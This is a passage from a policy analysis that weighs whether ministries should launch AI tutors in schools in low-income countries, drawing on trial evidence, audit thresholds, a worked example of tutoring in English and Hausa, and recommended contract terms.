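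An earlier analysis that Gatti and colleagues cite used a pass mark instead, and found that two-thirds of teachers knew at least 80 per cent of the fourth-grade curriculum. The share was above 90 per cent in Kenya and Uganda but only 25 per cent in Nigeria, where the survey covered four states. These figures come from different scoring methods, so they should not be combined, but the differences between countries are large enough that a ministry needs figures for its own country. Teachers' qualifications are a poor substitute for such figures, since many of the Nigerian teachers had studied beyond secondary school. In sub-Saharan Africa, the share of teachers with formal training also fell from 85 per cent in 2000 to 69 per cent in 2022, according to SCOPE's *Quality*, a page that tracks the UN's education goal.

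The teachers' four in ten is not comparable with the 86 per cent that the invented tutor scored in Hausa, because the questions are different, the surveys are old, and a teacher who fails a surprise test can still prepare a lesson from a book. For a fair comparison, the ministry could have a sample of local teachers anonymously mark the same pupil answers as the tutor. This would cost little because the test items already exist.

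Pupils who have phones may use an unapproved tutor if no approved one is available. IPA, a research organisation that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports in *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogota?* that more than 84 per cent of pupils in a study of public schools in Bogotá already used AI tools on their own, mainly for studying and research. If a ministry there refused a tested tutor, many pupils would probably keep using an ordinary chatbot, the kind that lowered exam scores in Turkey.

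### Human tutors on the phone

A ministry can also pay people to tutor by phone. An early trial in Botswana raised scores by 0.12 standard deviations. Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile education builds resilience during shocks in five countries*, then tested the approach in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda. A tutor called each primary pupil for about 20 minutes a week, usually for eight weeks, and taught basic arithmetic at the pupil's level. Families also received text messages.

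The calls and messages together raised scores by 0.321 SD on average and cost about US$11 per child, or roughly $4 per hour of one-to-one teaching over eight calls. Angrist and colleagues estimate that $100 buys 3.6 "learning-adjusted" years (years of high-quality schooling), or about 0.4 of a year per child. Text messages alone were far cheaper, but they raised scores by only 0.078 SD on average and had a clear effect in just two countries.

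The calls helped weak and strong pupils about equally, whereas Gemini did little for weaker pupils in Sierra Leone. The calls also worked at least as well when government teachers made them as when charity staff did. This matters for a ministry because programmes often lose their effect when governments take them over.

However, the trials took place during the pandemic, when many schools were closed. In Uganda, the share of fourth-graders in the comparison group who could divide fell from 17 to 10 per cent, while 48 per cent of those who got calls could divide by the end. The calls would probably help less when pupils also had lessons. Even during the closures, calls by charity staff in Nepal had no clear effect.

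The content of the calls matters too. *Live tutoring calls did not improve learning during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Crawfurd, Evans and colleagues, 2023) describes a programme in Sierra Leone in which teachers followed a script based on the latest radio lesson, whatever the child's level. More than 80 per cent of parents in the programme remembered the calls, but their children neither studied more overall nor learned more than other pupils. A ministry that compares an AI tutor with phone tutoring should therefore use the cost of phone tutoring that adjusts to each pupil.

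### Tools for teachers and checked practice

Another option is to give the AI to teachers. *Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) reports on an ongoing trial of ShaIA, a program that helps maths teachers in Bogotá plan lessons for pupils of different abilities. Early results from tests in November 2025, about three months after the first tests, suggest a gain of around 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.4 by a less reliable method.

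These figures are tentative because they come from only 29 of the study's 158 schools, the researchers did not choose those 29 at random, and some schools did not keep to their assigned group. In raw scores, pupils whose teachers had ShaIA got 34.8 per cent of questions right, compared with 31.6 per cent for the other pupils. The final tests were due before December 2026. IPA found that teachers reported little change in how they planned or taught, so it is unclear what produced the gain.

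A lesson planner lets a teacher catch an error before any pupil sees it. That is a strong protection in Bogotá, where the maths teachers had 20 years' experience on average and most had postgraduate training. It would be much weaker in a school where the teacher cannot tell whether the plan is right, and a single mistake there would reach the whole class.

Practice software that adapts to each pupil has a longer record. Adam and Lester describe a trial of Mindspark in India in which pupils gained 0.36 SD in maths and 0.22 SD in Hindi after four and a half months, and weaker pupils benefited most in relative terms. In Andhra Pradesh, pupils who used another program for about 35 hours over 17 months gained 0.43 SD, at $20 per pupil a year. Adam and Lester note that such software was promising before the recent surge in AI, so the gains may come mainly from practice at the right level, which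 a ministry can provide without a model that writes its own explanations.

### The case for launching now

One argument for launching now is that many pupils get little help. Classes in the World Bank surveys averaged 47 children, and pupils had a textbook less than half the time. In such a class, a child who gets stuck may wait the whole lesson for an answer or never ask.

However, the trials in Sierra Leone, Nigeria and Ghana found gains of roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation (SD). Angrist and colleagues cite a review in which the median gain from effective education programmes was 0.10 SD. The trial gains are net of any harm that the tutors' errors did to test scores. Teachers also make errors, which hardly anyone audits.

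Waiting also deprives pupils of help, and nobody records that loss. A pupil in grade 8 this year gets nothing from a tutor that passes its audit next year. A developer can also correct an error in a tutor for every pupil at once, without the one-by-one retraining a ministry needs when its teachers share the same misconception.

### The case for waiting

One reason to wait is that these gains come from supervised tutors working in English. A ministry planning a tutor in Hausa or Krio therefore has no measurements of how much students would learn from it or how many errors it would teach them.

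The pupils who receive most of the errors are also poorly placed to notice them. UNICEF's *Skills for an AI world* cites a survey of Mexican high school students in which 8 per cent said they regularly checked whether AI-generated information was accurate. *Education Technology* (Singh, Navarro-Sola and Oreopoulos, 2025), a review of research in developing countries, warns that subtly wrong explanations and too much help could reduce learning even while pupils appear more engaged. A ministry that looked only at usage figures could then expand a tutor that was reducing learning.

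A tutor can also spread one mistake widely. Suppose 200 teachers each have a class of 47 pupils and a 5 per cent chance of teaching a certain false rule. About ten classes, or 470 pupils, will learn it. If all the classes instead use one tutor that has a 5 per cent chance of teaching the rule consistently, probably nobody will learn it, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all 9,400 pupils will. The average is the same, but the worst case is worse and the mistake is harder to discover, because pupils from different classes can no longer notice that their teachers disagree.

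This argument is strong if nobody audits the tutor but fairly weak if somebody does, because an error that reaches 9,400 pupils is easy to find in a sample of conversations, and the developer can then correct it everywhere.

### Evidence that should change minds

Supporters of launching should change their minds if an audit in the pupils' language finds that the tutor marks the same work less accurately than local teachers do. They should also reconsider if pupils who have seen an error still repeat it months later, or if phone tutoring or practice software achieves the same gain for the same money.

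A year-long trial in the pupils' own language should persuade supporters of waiting if weaker pupils gained as much as others and few pupils learned errors. A cheaper audit would also provide substantial evidence if its upper limit for the tutor's rate of serious errors was below the teachers' own rate.

On present evidence, the case for launching is stronger in English-medium schools that use a recent model and have a teacher in the room, while the case for waiting is stronger in low-resource languages. Waiting is only justified if someone uses the time to run tests, because otherwise the ministry will know no more after a year's delay than it does now.

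A small pilot can produce some of that evidence. Singh and colleagues suggest checking within a few weeks how many planned sessions took place, how many minutes each pupil practised, whether the questions were at the right level and whether pupils were mastering new skills. A full trial is unlikely to find a gain if those figures are poor. The ministry still needs the audit even if they are good, because a tutor can keep pupils busy at the right level and still teach them something false.

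### Restricted launches

A ministry does not have to choose between every pupil and none.

It can limit the tutor to topics that passed the test. This suits a tutor with one or two clear weaknesses, such as fractions in Hausa. But each topic needs enough test items. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 5 per cent, the tutor has to answer about 60 items without a mistake, or about 93 with one. The software also has to recognise questions on blocked topics. A pupil who asks how three brothers should share half a field is asking about fractions without using the word, so testers should include disguised questions like this and count how many the software fails to block.

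Limiting the tutor to revision, as Tiffany Li suggests, protects pupils whose teacher missed the first lesson only if the software keeps the chat closed until they have completed a stored lesson.

Allowing the tutor only when a teacher is present comes closest to the conditions in Sierra Leone. The teacher can start the session with a code and stop it when something goes wrong. But a teacher who is unsure of the subject will mostly catch practical problems, such as a pupil typing the wrong question, and pupils can't use the tutor on the days when they have no other help.

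The ministry can also offer the tutor only in languages where it reaches a set accuracy. This is simple to enforce, and it gives the developer a reason to improve its accuracy in the others. It is also the harshest restriction, because pupils who read only an excluded language lose the tutor. They should at least get stored, teacher-checked lessons in that language.

### A worked decision for two languages

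The figures here are invented. The tutor from the earlier sections is right 95 per cent of the time in English. In Hausa it is right 90 per cent of the time on most topics but only 50 per cent on fractions, which make up a tenth of the questions. A right answer saves a pupil five minutes of being stuck. As in the deferral example, an unnoticed error takes 20 minutes to reteach, and pupils notice 15 per cent of errors. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, the average value of an answer in minutes is:

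5*p* − 0.85 × 20 × (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 17(1 − *p*)

This is positive when *p* is above 17/22, or about 77 per cent. The threshold for deferral was higher, at 88 per cent, because somebody else could then give the right answer after a short wait, whereas here the pupil would get no answer.

Suppose also that the ministry could buy stored lessons that cover 60 per cent of the questions in every topic and are right 99 per cent of the time. The table gives the minutes gained per 1,000 questions.

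| Option | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | 0 |
| Tutor for all questions | 3,900 | 1,920 |
| Tutor for everything except fractions | 3,510 | 2,520 |
| Stored lessons only | 2,870 | 2,870 |
| Stored lessons, then the tutor for other questions | 4,430 | 3,640 |
| Stored lessons, then the tutor except for fractions | 4,270 | 3,880 |

Even the unrestricted Hausa tutor looks worthwhile compared with no help, which is the argument for launching it, but it looks like poor value compared with stored lessons. In both languages, the best choice is to use stored lessons first and the tutor for what they don't cover. In Hausa, the ministry should also block the tutor from teaching fractions.

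The result depends heavily on the guess that a false rule takes 20 minutes to reteach. If it takes an hour, the unrestricted Hausa tutor loses 2,840 minutes per 1,000 questions, so pupils would be better off with no help. Blocking fractions would reduce the loss to 540 minutes, but the best choice in Hausa would be stored lessons alone. The English tutor would still gain 2,200 minutes. A ministry can replace the guess with a measured figure by timing the correction lessons that follow an audit.

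The questions that the stored lessons don't answer may also be harder than average, which would make the last two rows too optimistic. The table leaves out cost, so before signing, the ministry should work out how many minutes of phone calls the same budget would buy.

### Limits that trigger a pause

The ministry should set its limits before launch, before anyone has a stake in defending the tutor. Suppose it decides that no more than 5 per cent of messages in any language may contain an error, and that auditors check one message from each of 600 conversations. Thirty errors would put the estimate at the limit. With 41 errors, or 6.8 per cent, the lower end of the 95 per cent interval would be above the limit.

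| What happens | What the ministry does |
|---|---|
| Teachers confirm that the tutor is teaching a false rule | Blocks the topic the same day and arranges a correction |
| Auditors find 31 to 40 errors in 600 messages | Switches that language to stored lessons and orders a second sample |
| Auditors find 41 or more | Pauses the tutor in that language |
| The model changes without notice | Restores the old version, or pauses until the new one passes the test |
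| The company stops supplying complete logs | Pauses the tutor until the logs are available |

The tutor in the audit example made 36 errors in 600 Hausa messages, so its Hausa pupils would move to stored lessons while auditors drew another sample. Its English version made 12 errors and would stay in use. Without the middle step, the ministry would have to pause a tutor on weak evidence or leave it running until the evidence was overwhelming.

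Pausing the tutor also takes help away from pupils, so the stored lessons should stay available. One named official should have the power to order a pause without waiting for a committee. The tutor can return once it passes a test on new items and the affected pupils have received corrections. Permanent withdrawal makes sense if repeated repairs fail, if another option helps pupils more for the same money, or if the school cannot keep up the supervision expected at launch.

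### What to put in the contract

These limits are useless if the company controls the information. A contract should therefore cover at least four matters:

- **Error reports.** The company reports every serious error within a few days, with the language, the topic and the number of pupils who saw it. It also pays its share of the correction.
- **Model changes.** The company gives perhaps 30 days' notice of a new model or new instructions, and keeps the old version running until the new one passes. If it buys the model from another provider, it needs a similar promise from that provider.
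- **Logs.** The company gives the ministry's auditors access to the full log.
- **Exit.** The ministry can pause or leave without a penalty. It keeps the stored lessons and the logs in a usable format, and the company deletes its own copies of pupils' data.

The contract should also state a separate minimum accuracy for each language. Payment should not depend on minutes of use, since that would reward the company for keeping pupils talking whether or not they learn.

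### What official guidance asks for

UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* (updated in 2025) has ten requirements for governments and companies, including safety, privacy, non-discrimination, transparency and accountability. It also says that buying an AI system brings its own responsibilities, so a ministry cannot leave all of this to the seller. ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025) also calls for non-discrimination throughout the life of an AI system, and for effective remedies when children's rights are harmed.

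UNICEF's requirement on non-discrimination is a good basis for demanding accuracy in each language, because a tutor that is wrong nearly three times as often in Hausa as in English gives Hausa-speaking children a worse service. The headings of UNICEF's ten requirements do not mention such accuracy, so before writing a contract, a ministry should check UNICEF's detailed recommendations, UNESCO's guidance and national law for a more specific duty.

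A buyer should not expect companies to volunteer the evidence. Some participants in a discussion described in UNICEF's *From principles to practice* said there was still too little incentive to test AI for child safety and non-discrimination before release. A large buyer can create that incentive by refusing to pay for any language in which the company has not published a test.
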